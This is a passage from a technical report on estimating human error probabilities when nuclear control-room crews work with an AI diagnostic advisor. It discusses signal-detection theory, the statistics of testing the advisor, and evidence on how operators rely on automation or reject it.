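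Two observers can do better by adding their evidence with suitable weights. Let their sensitivities be d₁ and d₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their noise. The best weights are proportional to d₁ − ρ·d₂ for the first observer and d₂ − ρ·d₁ for the second, and they give a joint sensitivity of

d_joint = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρ·d₁·d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

The table applies this to two equally good observers. In the last column, each observer working alone would fail 1% of the time, as the unaided crew does in the running case.

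| Correlation ρ | Joint sensitivity if each has d = 2 | Joint error rate if each has d = 2 | Joint error rate if each fails 1% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 7.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 12.4% | 0.36% |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 15.2% | 0.85% |

A second observer could cut the failure probability twentyfold if the two observers' noise is independent, but by only 15% if the correlation is 0.9. An advisor that reads the same instruments as the crew is likely to be nearer the high-correlation end of the table, particularly when a sensor has failed. The last column depends on the extreme tails of a normal distribution, and a stuck gauge does not produce normally distributed noise. The figures show how correlation limits the benefit, but they are not suitable as HEPs.

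The benefit also shrinks when one observer is much better than the other. If the crew has d = 2, the advisor has d = 3 and ρ is 0.5, the joint sensitivity is 3.06, barely above the advisor's own. At ρ = 2/3 the crew's weight falls to zero, so the joint sensitivity equals the advisor's.

#### Setting the alert threshold for the pair

Designers usually set the monitor's alert threshold to give the best detection and false-alarm rates for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for the operator and monitor together, because their joint performance depends strongly on how the threshold interacts with the operator's monitoring strategy. They concluded that adjusting the monitor to the operator's workload could greatly improve joint performance.

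An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the operator looks for a rupture only after an alert. A monitor with d = 2 and a neutral threshold detects 84% of ruptures and raises false alerts in 16% of other events. If the operator confirms 90% of the genuine alerts, the pair detects about 76% of ruptures. A lower threshold could raise the monitor's detection rate to 98%, but false alerts would then occur in 52% of other events. If the operator still confirmed 90% of genuine alerts, the pair would detect about 88% of ruptures. If the extra checking reduced that share to 75%, the pair would detect about 74%, slightly fewer than before.

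### Why real pairs fall short of the bound

The formula assumes that the observers share all their evidence. An advisor that displays only "rupture" or "no rupture" doesn't show whether a case is clear or marginal. The supplement *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* describes the best response to such a label, which is to shift one's own cutoff depending on the label. If operator and advisor both have d = 2 and independent noise, an operator who did this perfectly would be wrong 9.7% of the time, compared with 7.9% if they could pool all the evidence.

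People also use the labels badly. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave participants an aid that was right 93% of the time and compared their results with seven statistical models of collaboration. They designed the experiments to explain why people with aids do worse than they would if they combined the evidence ideally. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the shortfall in a more realistic setting.

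Showing operators how certain an aid is may not be enough to make them use it well. In McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2020), an aid with d = 3 gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. Participants performed close to the level of the least efficient models, and they used the aid much less efficiently than people working in pairs used each other's judgements. McCarley attributes this to strong disuse, meaning that participants disregarded advice that would have helped them.

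Disuse is the opposite of automation bias and affects a different part of the estimate. A crew that ignores good advice has an hR not much below h0, so the advisor helps little even if its mistakes rarely mislead anyone. The evidence comes from short detection tasks, however, which do not meet Sanderson's condition of qualified people facing realistic demands. It shows that the bound is a poor prediction for human-machine pairs, but not how far below it a control-room crew would fall.

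### Do human-AI pairs beat their better member?

The broadest recent evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

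*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already found a shortfall of 0.23 in studies of mostly non-generative AI, which is closer to the advisor in the running case. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks this result down into a gain of 0.46 when the human was better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

For a PRA, the comparison with the unaided crew usually matters more, because that crew is what the plant has without the advisor. The evidence on that comparison is encouraging. But the shortfall against the better member means that the analyst cannot treat the advisor's accuracy as a minimum for the joint system. If a vendor's tests show that the advisor is right in 98% of ruptures, the crew and advisor together may still do worse, since operators may reject correct advice.

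These averages cannot supply an HEP because the studies combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, and their results varied greatly. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their AI agents may have missed studies or extracted wrong numbers, and that their own checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

They also found that human-AI pairs did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This seems to conflict with Dekker and Woods, but the analysis was exploratory and cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

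Some human-AI pairs do outperform both members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with a language model and a conventional optimisation algorithm scored 0.534 on average. The better score without one of the pair, from either people with the algorithm or the language model with the algorithm, was 0.484.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, offer a theoretical reason why such gains are uncommon. They consider rules that combine two members' answers and confidence levels, and argue that no such rule can beat the better member once the members' errors are too strongly correlated. Their correlation threshold is an approximation for members who are right about half the time. For two members who are right 80% of the time, they quote a threshold of 0.8, but their fuller formula gives 3.2, which is above the maximum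 possible correlation of 1. An analyst can conclude that shared errors reduce the benefit, but should not use the threshold for a control room. The theory also does not cover discussion that produces new answers.

### Objections to a joint estimate

A joint estimate strictly holds only for the pair that produced it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* defines a pair's advantage over its members relative to one protocol, one task and one dataset, so a different display or a smaller rupture could change the result. The same limitation applies to hR and hW, because crews also produce those numbers with a particular display. Testing several crews with different rupture sizes and instrument failures would make the estimate more general, but another plant would still have to show that its control room works similarly.

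A designer also cannot tell from a joint estimate what to fix, because hJ, like a single multiplier, does not show whether the cause is wrong advice, a confusing display or a crew that ignores good advice.

Defenders of the joint approach can reply that analysing the pair involves more than estimating its failure probability. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, by Dominic Furniss of the consultancy Human Reliability, proposes mapping every step that people and AI take and each point where information passes between them, then looking for ways each step could fail. Furniss recommends first finding out how people actually work. In an intensive care unit he studied, experienced nurses sometimes gave urgent drugs without a prescription when no doctor was available. An AI system based on the hospital's formal rules might have stopped them. Crews may have similar unwritten habits, such as telephoning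 a colleague in the plant before they trust a reading, and a new advisor could disrupt them. The map can locate such weaknesses, but it doesn't provide probabilities.

The most serious objection is that the analyst cannot update a joint estimate when the vendor changes the advisor. In the tree, the analyst would enter the new w, but hJ is a single figure with no separate term for the advisor. The analyst can partly solve this by recording in every simulator run whether the advice was right, then splitting the results into hR and hW for use in the tree.

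However, the tree's update may be wrong if crews check the advisor less when it is more reliable, as Strigini and colleagues warned. Suppose w halves from 0.02 to 0.01 but hW doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The HEP is then 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.00798, so the better software has not reduced risk. To find out whether hW had risen, the plant would need new trials with the updated advisor after crews had got used to it.

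## Estimating how often the advisor is wrong in the scenario

The tree needs w, the probability that the advice is wrong given that the accident has happened and the plant is in the state being analysed. Vendors usually report test accuracy instead, which is the share of right answers on a test set. The error rate on that set can be far from w, because the vendor chooses the test cases and their proportions.

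Suppose 2% of a vendor's test cases are tube ruptures with a failed sensor. The advisor is right in 60% of these and in 99.8% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.998 + 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 0.99. The vendor can truthfully report 99% accuracy, but w for a rupture with a failed sensor is 0.4. With the earlier values of hR and hW, that gives an HEP of about 0.12.

The analyst also needs the advisor's accuracy at the time when the crew would act on the display, which can be lower than its final accuracy. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) cites a neural network by Ateya and Salman that identified simulated accidents with a final accuracy of 99.88%, but 97.1% within 100 seconds of the fault. The error rate at the earlier point is about 24 times the final one.

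The test must also score the answer the crew will use. Li and Groth (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* that a model may detect an abnormal condition and still fail to separate its root cause from the symptoms. A display that shows "low reactor pressure" during a tube rupture is accurate but does not give the crew a diagnosis.

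### How many trials a claim needs

If the advisor is wrong with probability w, it gets through n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of w at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − w)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives w ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the trials contain one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The table shows both bounds for the running case.

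| Claim about w | Why the analyst might need it | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.027 | Break-even value in the running case | About 110 | About 175 |
| Below 0.01 | One wrong diagnosis in a hundred ruptures | About 300 | About 470 |
| Below 0.008 | Break-even if the crew always fails after wrong advice | About 375 | About 590 |
| Below 0.000001 | Order of magnitude that Bye gives for nuclear process control | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

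Testing alone cannot support the rate in the last row, because no plant could run three million simulated accidents with a crew's advisor. Bye contrasts this rate with an accuracy of 94%, which would be too low even with a crew to catch the mistakes. If the advisor were 94% accurate for tube ruptures, w would be 0.06 and the HEP about 0.02, twice the unaided value.

The bound is a cautious limit, but PRAs generally use mean values with an uncertainty distribution around them. A common way to get a mean from error-free trials is a Bayesian estimate with the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for an unknown probability, which gives 0.5/(n + 1). After 110 error-free trials the mean is about 0.0045, and the HEP is 0.0033 instead of the 0.01 that the upper bound implies. An analyst who reports only the 0.0033 hides the fact that the same evidence is compatible with an advisor that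 brings no benefit.

All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent and representative of the accident. Vendors can also undermine them by correcting the software after an error and rerunning the same cases, because an error-free rerun on cases the developers have studied does not count as a new set of trials.

### Why simulator runs count for less than they seem to

A study from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute shows how quickly a large number of trials can shrink. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, trained neural networks to tell apart three accidents in a simulated 900-megawatt pressurized water reactor: a loss of coolant, a steam generator tube rupture and a main steam line break. Using 19 instrument signals, the networks classified the accidents they had been trained on with 100% accuracy.

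The tube rupture data consist of 465 five-minute windows cut from only 15 simulated ruptures, covering five break sizes in each of three loops. Each rupture was cut into 31 windows starting ten seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share 290 of their 300 seconds. Kim and colleagues set aside 15% of the windows for testing, about 70 for the tube rupture. The upper bound on w would be about 4% if these were 70 independent trials, but it is about 18% if the 15 ruptures are the trials.

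Even 18% may be too favourable to the advisor. Kim and colleagues describe splitting the data by window, so windows from one simulated rupture could fall into both the training and the test data. The network may have been tested on ruptures it had partly seen in training. Keeping every window from a run on the same side of the split would fix this, but it would leave only two or three ruptures for the test.

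The runs are not a random sample of real ruptures either. Kim and colleagues chose the break sizes on a regular grid, used a single simulator and did not include failed sensors. They note that simulated data may differ from plant data. Their classes also record only the type of accident, so this test would never count naming the wrong generator as an error.

The study aimed to find out whether a network can recognise accidents it was not trained on, so these points are not a criticism of it. An analyst who used its 100% as evidence for w would be using the result for a different purpose.

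### Tests on unseen accidents

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of accidents always misdiagnoses an accident that is not on the list, so w is 1. Some recent work therefore lets the model answer "unknown", which moves cases in the tree from wrong advice to no advice.

Kim and colleagues left one accident type at a time out of the training data and added a method called OpenMax. It compares the network's output for a new case with the typical output for each trained accident, and it assigns probability to "unknown" if the new case is far from all of them. The method detected all the left-out tube ruptures and losses of coolant. It detected 99%, 89% or 38% of the left-out steam line breaks, depending on which activation function (a small mathematical step inside the network) they used. These are the best results over several settings of the method, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge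 that a plant will generally have no data on unexpected situations for choosing the setting.

Aseeri (2026), in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, goes further by withholding whole families of accidents from the Nuclear Power Plant Accident Data (NPPAD), a public set of simulated accidents. The method, SCOPE, scores how unusual each run is compared with known accidents and sets the rejection threshold from separate calibration runs, so that the chance of rejecting a known accident stays below a limit the user chooses. Aseeri calibrates on whole runs because overlapping windows are not independent.

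This guarantee is the closest these studies come to a number that a PRA could use directly, but it belongs to a different branch of the tree. It limits how often the advisor stays silent in a known accident, not how often it gives a confident diagnosis in an unknown one. For the unknown case, Ohemeng and Sheldon report an AUROC of 0.884 for SCOPE. This means that if one unseen run and one known run are chosen at random, the known run gets the higher score for unusualness about 12% of the time. The guarantee also depends on the calibration runs and future runs being interchangeable, and a real accident may differ from every run in the simulator.

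### Tests with failed sensors

To estimate w for the failed-sensor scenario, the analyst would simulate tube ruptures and corrupt the signals that the advisor reads. The analyst would vary the break size, power level, timing and type of sensor fault, count each run as one trial, and withhold the runs from the advisor's developers. Separate campaigns for the scenarios with and without a failed sensor are better than one mixed campaign, because the two w values enter different parts of the PRA. Supporting the same bound on w in both scenarios then takes twice as many runs.

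In the tube rupture, the plant is damaged and a sensor fault hides it. Published tests have mostly examined an easier case. Stefenon and Yow (2026), in *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization*, copied readings from simulated accidents into data from normal operation, to imitate a faulty sensor that makes an undamaged plant look damaged. Their model scored above 0.96 on accuracy and three related measures, but this test only shows whether it raises false alarms when the plant is normal. Stefenon and Yow also simulated malfunctions at extreme settings, up to 1,000% of normal values, and say that their injected readings don't reproduce gradual drift or calibration bias.

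*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) tests the effect of missing signals more directly, simulating six kinds of sensor failure on data from 11,573 plasma experiments at a British fusion device. In the hardest case, the sensors failed just before the plasma became unstable. Prediction error rose by 212% for an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, and by 37% for a simpler model based on summary statistics. The LSTM's alarms detected none of the instabilities in this case, but they detected all of them when Gupta filled the missing readings with average values.

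A detection rate of 100% means little without the rate of false alarms, because a model that raises an alarm every time could also reach it. But the same network went from detecting none to detecting all because of a choice about how to fill gaps in the data. Gupta's result concerns alarms in fusion devices rather than diagnoses in fission plants, but an analyst can still conclude from it that the campaign has to test the complete software that the plant will install, including the part that cleans the signals.

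Gaps in the data are not unusual. *Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Production Based on Neural Normal Stochastic Process* (2025) used five datasets in which 10% to 14% of the values were missing. An LSTM detector it tested for comparison had F1 scores of only 66% to 76% (F1 combines missed faults and false alarms). The task was to detect anomalies, not to name accidents, so these figures are not estimates of w. But they suggest that an analyst should expect worse results than the near-perfect ones models achieve on clean simulator data.

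### Tests of language models

Language models add another problem because their answers do not come from a fixed list. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant that combines live measurements with an operator's question, such as whether it is safe to increase reactor power. The answer can be partly right, or right with a misleading reason. The analyst therefore has to write down what makes an answer wrong for the HFE before counting errors. In the running case, an answer would be wrong if a crew that followed it would not isolate the damaged generator.

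*Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) illustrates the difficulty in a nuclear setting. Its language model builds a logical model of how a system's functions depend on one another, which operators can query about faults. The language model extracted the elements with high accuracy. According to the paper, however, this score does not show how much damage a missing critical element does, and the framework still needs testing with reworded or adversarial questions and with real users.

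*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026), an evaluation from another industry, measured how often language models correctly diagnosed a simulated underwater vehicle whose centre of gravity had shifted. Each model received three tiers of prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked the true cause first in 75%, 70% and 43% of trials, and placed it among its top three causes in 85%, 90% and 85%. The best of the smaller, locally run models ranked it first in only 20% to 30%.

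These results show that w depends on the design of the display. GPT-5.5's first answer was wrong in 25% to 57% of trials, which is the relevant range if the screen shows only that answer. The true cause was missing from its three candidates in 10% to 15% of trials, but a crew shown all three has to choose among them, which changes hR. An analyst therefore can't combine the w of one display with the hR of another. The results are weak evidence of how a specialised system, or a newer model, would diagnose a tube rupture.

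Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, tested language models on industrial sensor data and found that they worked best with statistical summaries instead of raw readings. The models often struggled to calibrate their predictions over repeated fault cycles. An operator who had used such a system through several faults would therefore have reason to doubt that its stated confidence had become more reliable with experience.

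### Evidence from outside the simulator

Software reliability methods can supply part of the estimate. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has developed a framework for digital control equipment that combines hazard, reliability and consequence analysis. It estimates the probability of common-cause failures, where one cause disables several components together. Such methods can help estimate the probability that the advisor has a frozen screen, a lost data link or a fault shared by two redundant units. These failures mostly belong to the branch where the advisor gives no diagnosis, so they contribute little to w.

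Testing gives stronger evidence when software has a narrow job. Bye describes a machine-learning controller that maintained the level in a chemical plant's tank, and argues that engineers can test such a controller for its intended use if they limit its inputs and outputs. A diagnosis advisor's outputs are easy to limit, since it can be restricted to a short list of accidents and have no connection to any valve. Its inputs are much harder to limit because they describe the state of the whole plant during an accident.

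PRA analysts trust operating experience more than any other evidence for pumps and valves, but it is nearly useless for estimating w in a rare accident. Engineers at a plant could run the advisor for ten years with the display hidden from the crew and learn how often it raises false diagnoses, loses its inputs or disagrees with the operators. If no tube rupture occurred in those years, they would have no trials from which to estimate w. They could replay recordings from real ruptures at other plants as a valuable check on the simulator, but even ten correct diagnoses out of ten would leave an upper bound of 26% on w. Experience with other advisors is also hard to transfer, because most earlier AI applications in the nuclear industry were tailored to specific, detailed scenarios, according to the Swedish nuclear regulator (SSM, 2025).

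That leaves expert judgement, which analysts already use for many human error probabilities. The inputs to Wen's network show its weakness. "Model uncertainty" has the same probability range there as network communication failure, input and output connection failure, and insufficient storage. Four such different failures are unlikely to have the same probability, so the range looks like a generic placeholder. Wen's study also leaves machine-learning controllers for later work, so an analyst should not reuse the range for a neural network.

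Experts are better placed to answer narrower questions than to estimate w directly. A reactor engineer can estimate what share of ruptures would coincide with a failed pressure sensor, or whether the simulator reproduces a small leak well. Someone who knows the training data can say which accidents are missing from it. The analyst can use these answers to decide which cases to include in the campaign and how wide to make the uncertainty range on w. If the experts instead estimated w themselves, without any trials, a reviewer would have no way to check the number.

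### What changes w after the analysis

An advisor's w can change overnight if the vendor installs a new version, whereas a pressure sensor of the same make usually keeps roughly the same failure rate for years. The update may improve the advisor's average performance and still make it worse on tube ruptures, for example if the model loses some skill on old accidents while learning new ones. Ohemeng and Sheldon cite work by Liu and colleagues in which a model learned new faults from the NPPAD data in five stages and reached an average accuracy of 91.36%. Because that figure averages over stages and faults, the analyst cannot use it to see how accuracy changed for any one accident.

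The plant can keep a set of simulated ruptures that the vendor has never seen and reuse it after each update, running the old and new versions on it and examining the runs where they differ. If the new version also makes no errors in the same 300 runs, the same bound applies to it. But once the vendor learns which runs failed and trains on them, the plant needs a new set. A PRA team should agree with the vendor in advance on who holds the test runs, and record the software version next to the value of w.

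Plant readings also move gradually away from those in the training data as equipment ages and maintenance staff replace and recalibrate instruments. A monitor for unusual inputs is a sensible precaution but may miss small shifts. Ohemeng and Sheldon built a statistical detector that flagged 96.61% of the samples from simulated accidents, with a false alarm rate of 0.98%. When they added a synthetic sensor drift of half a standard deviation, as an attacker might, it flagged only 1.5%, barely above its false alarm rate. Whether a drift of that size would also change a diagnosis depends on the advisor, and plant staff can check this by adding the same drift to their test runs.

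Unlike the repeatable machine-learning software that Bye describes, a language model can also give different answers to the same prompt when neither the software nor the plant has changed. The cause of the variation matters for the estimate. Suppose two models both have a w of 0.1. One gives a random wrong answer 10% of the time in every rupture, while the other is always wrong in one type of rupture out of ten and always right in the rest. Asking three times and taking the majority answer lowers w to about 0.028 for the first model, if the repeated answers are independent, but leaves it at 0.1 for the second.

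A hundred answers to one simulated rupture measure how much the model varies on that rupture, so they should not be counted as a hundred trials. A campaign should include many different ruptures, with several wordings of the prompt for each if operators type their own questions. Engineers can configure a model to return the same answer each time, which makes the results reproducible, but that answer may be wrong.

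### The objection that no such number can be defended

A reviewer might object to assigning any failure probability to an AI system. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) describes language models' black-box reasoning as a fundamental barrier to their use in safety-critical environments, because it conflicts with the nuclear industry's safety principles. A related argument is that software doesn't fail at random. Given the same inputs, a fixed neural network is always right or always wrong, so it may seem to have no failure probability.

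The second argument is mistaken about where the randomness comes from. Nobody knows in advance which rupture will occur, how large the break will be, or which sensors will have failed. The probability w is the chance that the plant will face one of the ruptures that the network gets wrong, and it makes sense even if the network always gives the same answer to the same input. The black-box argument is stronger. If engineers cannot explain why the advisor was right in 300 simulated ruptures, they have little basis for expecting it to be right in a rupture unlike those, and more trials of the same kind won't help.

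Returning to an interface rating does not avoid the problem, however, because the rating silently assumes a value of w. With hR at 0.002 and hW at 0.3, an analyst who rates the interface as "good" in SPAR-H, and so reduces the HEP to 0.005, has assumed that

w = (0.005 − 0.002) / 0.298 ≈ 0.01

Supporting this value would take about 300 independent, representative trials without an error. A "nominal" rating also assumes a w of no more than 0.027, even though it appears to take no credit. These implied values depend on hR and hW, and different crew data would change them, but any rating implies some combination of w, hR and hW.

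This reply shows only that the interface rating is no safer. It doesn't strengthen a weak estimate of w. A reviewer who thinks no evidence can support a value below 1 should ask the analyst to set w to 1, which raises the HEP in the running case to 0.3. On that view, the plant should not install the display, whatever its interface rating.

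## Estimating what operators do with right and wrong advice

The 0.3 in that last case is hW, the crew's HEP after wrong advice. Both this number and the 0.002 used for hR, the HEP after right advice, are invented. A failure probability near 0.3 is easy to measure, since twenty crews would produce about six failures, but few counts from control rooms have been published. Studies of helpful aids are more common, but a probability of 0.002 is too small to measure directly in any realistic number of simulator runs.

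### Wrong indications in nuclear simulators

The experiment closest to the running case used a computerised procedure system. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 pilot study at a training simulator. The study examined three kinds of failure: the system evaluated procedure steps wrongly, lost the operators' place in the procedure, or shut down completely. The system resembled the one in the AP1000, a modern Westinghouse reactor. The AP1000 system compares plant readings with each step's requirement and marks the step as met or not met. Each mark is a small piece of advice that operators can check against the instruments.

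*Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) summarises the Halden project's 2017 report on the study, HWR-1198. When an evaluation was wrong, the screen might show a red cross although the plant met the requirement, or a green checkmark although it did not. Participants noticed the false red crosses but not the false green checkmarks. A red cross gives an operator a reason to look again, whereas a green checkmark lets the crew move on to the next step.

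These participants were not licensed operators. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and the problem did not appear. Bye attributes this to the plant's conduct of operations, the rules for how crews work, which prescribe this style and were part of the crew's training.

Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, describe the first study slightly differently. They report that the operators always double-checked the steps, whatever the system indicated, but still sometimes missed its wrong indications. If so, telling operators to check would not be enough. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a discrepancy is hardest to detect when the display wrongly shows what the operators expect.

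Neither account gives the number of crews or of missed indications, so an analyst cannot calculate a rate. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of crews. If five crews each met one false checkmark and all five missed it, the 95% lower bound on the miss probability would be 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55. If five other crews all caught theirs, their upper bound would be 0.45, and the two groups would clearly differ. But Bye writes of "the crew" in the follow-up, which may mean there was only one. With one crew and one caught error, the upper bound would be 0.95, so only higher miss probabilities could be ruled out.

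The difference between crosses and checkmarks matters in the tube rupture example. Suppose half of the advisor's wrong diagnoses surprise the crew, who then fail with probability 0.1, and the other half match what the crew already suspects, in which case they fail with probability 0.5. The average is 0.3, as before. If a software update removes only the surprising errors, w falls from 0.02 to 0.01, but hW rises to 0.5 because only the plausible errors remain. The HEP becomes 0.0070, whereas the tree gives 0.0050 if hW is left unchanged. The analyst therefore needs to know which errors the vendor has fixed as well as how many.

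### Over-reliance and rejection in operation

Four French N4 reactors, which started operating in the late 1990s, have a partially automated system that selects the emergency procedure from the state of the plant, a task close to diagnosis. Fernandes and colleagues, drawing on a description by Tasset and Labarthe from 2000, report that crews showed signs of over-reliance and accepted the system's recommendations when in doubt.

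Crews at these plants also departed from the system. During an incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in May 1998, operators decided to take actions that the current procedure did not require, and they lost time by working outside the system. The model should include both behaviours, because accepting a recommendation despite doubts raises hW if the recommendation is wrong, and departing from a sound recommendation and losing time raises hR. The N4 reports show that both occur in real control rooms but give no rate for either.

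Fernandes and colleagues also describe operators checking a system less as they gained experience with it. The operators tried a prototype procedure system that carried out most steps automatically, with a paper copy of the procedure beside them. Most used the paper at first to verify the system, then stopped once it had performed as expected. In a second set of sessions, the operators had got to know the system in a group beforehand, and they did not use the paper copy at all. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as trust building up faster. These observations suggest how hW might change with experience but not how large it is.

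Evidence about human advisors is relevant to hR. Many plants have a shift technical advisor, whose task is to give the crew an independent view. According to Bye, a study with Swedish operators found that the advisor helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crew's performance in general. One plausible reason is that the advisor acted as a team member and took on tasks from the supervisor. The advisor seemed to have a better overview when watching the crew on video from another room. This explanation does not carry over to software, which would not be given spare tasks. But the result is a reason not to assume that a second opinion lowers the HEP just because it is usually right.

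Recent nuclear experiments have mostly measured things other than how operators respond to right and wrong advice. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines how the level of automation affects workload and trust in a simulated nuclear plant. Neither workload nor trust converts into a failure probability, since operators can trust a display and still check it. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (December 2025) reviews how failing sensors and displays affect operators. This is close to the case of an AI advisor, but the report grew out of a 2010 draft and concerns conventional digital systems.

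### Process-control experiments with students

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to an AI advisor in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. Their 47 participants dealt with process upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant, with or without a system that detected anomalies and recommended procedures and specific settings. The system combined a probabilistic model of the plant, built from expert knowledge, with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Participants who had it performed significantly better and reported less workload. The effect on situational awareness is less clear. Abbas and colleagues report an increase, but also warn that awareness may fall and that people may over-rely on the system.

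*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a similar formaldehyde experiment with four groups of 23 people, one of which had AI support. Most participants were chemical engineering master's students, and their mean age was 25. The groups received different combinations of alarm rationalisation, on-screen procedures and AI support, so the design can separate the benefit of the AI from that of better alarms.

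Comparing groups with and without the aid gives only the combined HEP unless the analyst counts the runs with wrong advice separately. If the aid was always right, the comparison gives hR but no information about hW, however many people took part.

An older study described by Abbas and colleagues shows what such a comparison can contribute to hR. In 2012 Hsieh and others tested an aid for choosing the right procedure in abnormal conditions at a nuclear plant. The 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. The aid cut both errors and decision time by 25% and raised accuracy by 18%.

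Applied to the running case, a 25% cut would lower the HEP only from 0.01 to 0.0075. If the aid was always right, that is hR, almost four times the 0.002 assumed so far. The break-even value of w then becomes

(0.01 − 0.0075) / (0.3 − 0.0075) ≈ 0.0085

so the advisor would have to be right in more than 99.1% of ruptures to help, instead of 97.3%. But the ratio may not hold for trained crews. If both percentages are relative changes in the same decisions, the students were wrong about 42% of the time without the aid and 31% with it. An aid that corrects a quarter of the errors among people who are often wrong might correct a larger or smaller share of the rare errors that licensed crews make.

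### Automation bias in the cockpit

The classic experiments on automation bias come from aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Students who had the computer did worse on the monitoring task than those who did not. They missed events that it did not report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

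In 2001, Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots alone and in pairs, and found that the pairs were not better protected against these errors. So hW may not be low just because several people see the advisor's display. If two operators checked independently and each missed a wrong diagnosis with probability 0.3, both would miss it only 9% of the time, but the cockpit result suggests a figure much nearer 30%.

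The crew at the plant simulator in the Halden follow-up had extra people, and the plant had also trained them to verify each step, which helps to explain the result. An analyst who wants credit for a second checker should therefore look for this training, a written rule for checking, and simulator runs in which the checker catches wrong advice.

### What "over-reliance" means in a study

Most recent experiments report a rate of over-reliance, but its meaning varies. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three ways in which researchers define excessive reliance:

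- People accept more of the system's suggestions than its accuracy justifies.
- They accept incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones.
- They accept incorrect suggestions when they would have been right alone more often than correct suggestions when they would have been wrong.

None of these gives hW directly. Suppose an advisor is right in 98% of cases and a crew accepts 98% of its diagnoses. By the first definition the crew is not over-reliant, but it could be accepting every wrong diagnosis and rejecting about 2% of the right ones, in which case hW is 1.

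*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses two simpler terms. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both, but only in cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. In Lee and colleagues' tube rupture model, q is the chance of keeping a right assessment against wrong advice, and r is the chance of giving up a wrong assessment after right advice. The over-reliance rate in *Adjust for Trust*, O, corresponds roughly to 1 − q, and its under-reliance rate, U, to 1 − r.

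With b for the probability that the person's first answer is wrong, that model's formulas become

hR = b·U
hW = 1 − (1 − b)·(1 − O)

With invented values of b = 0.05, U = 0.4 and O = 0.3, hR is 0.02 and hW is about 0.34. Using the under-reliance rate U as hR in the PRA would overstate hR by a factor of 20, while using the over-reliance rate O as hW would understate hW slightly. The formulas assume, as the model does, that people decide before they see the advice.

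### Converting one experiment into hW

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with participants recruited through the online platform Prolific in decisions about tutoring, and reports a rate that needs less conversion. Like hW, it measures how often people were wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, not just whether they accepted the advice. When the AI displayed only a label, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and the Prolific participants in 75.5%. A control group that saw no AI suggestion was wrong significantly less often on the same kind of question, so the wrong suggestions caused some of the errors.

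If the analyst enters the tutors' rate as hW, with w at 0.02 and hR at 0.002, the HEP is 0.0152. The advisor would raise the crew's failure probability by half. But the 66% includes questions that the tutors would have got wrong anyway, and a trained crew has a much lower failure rate of its own on a tube rupture. Let b be the error rate of the control group and a the probability that wrong advice misleads someone who would otherwise have been right. Then

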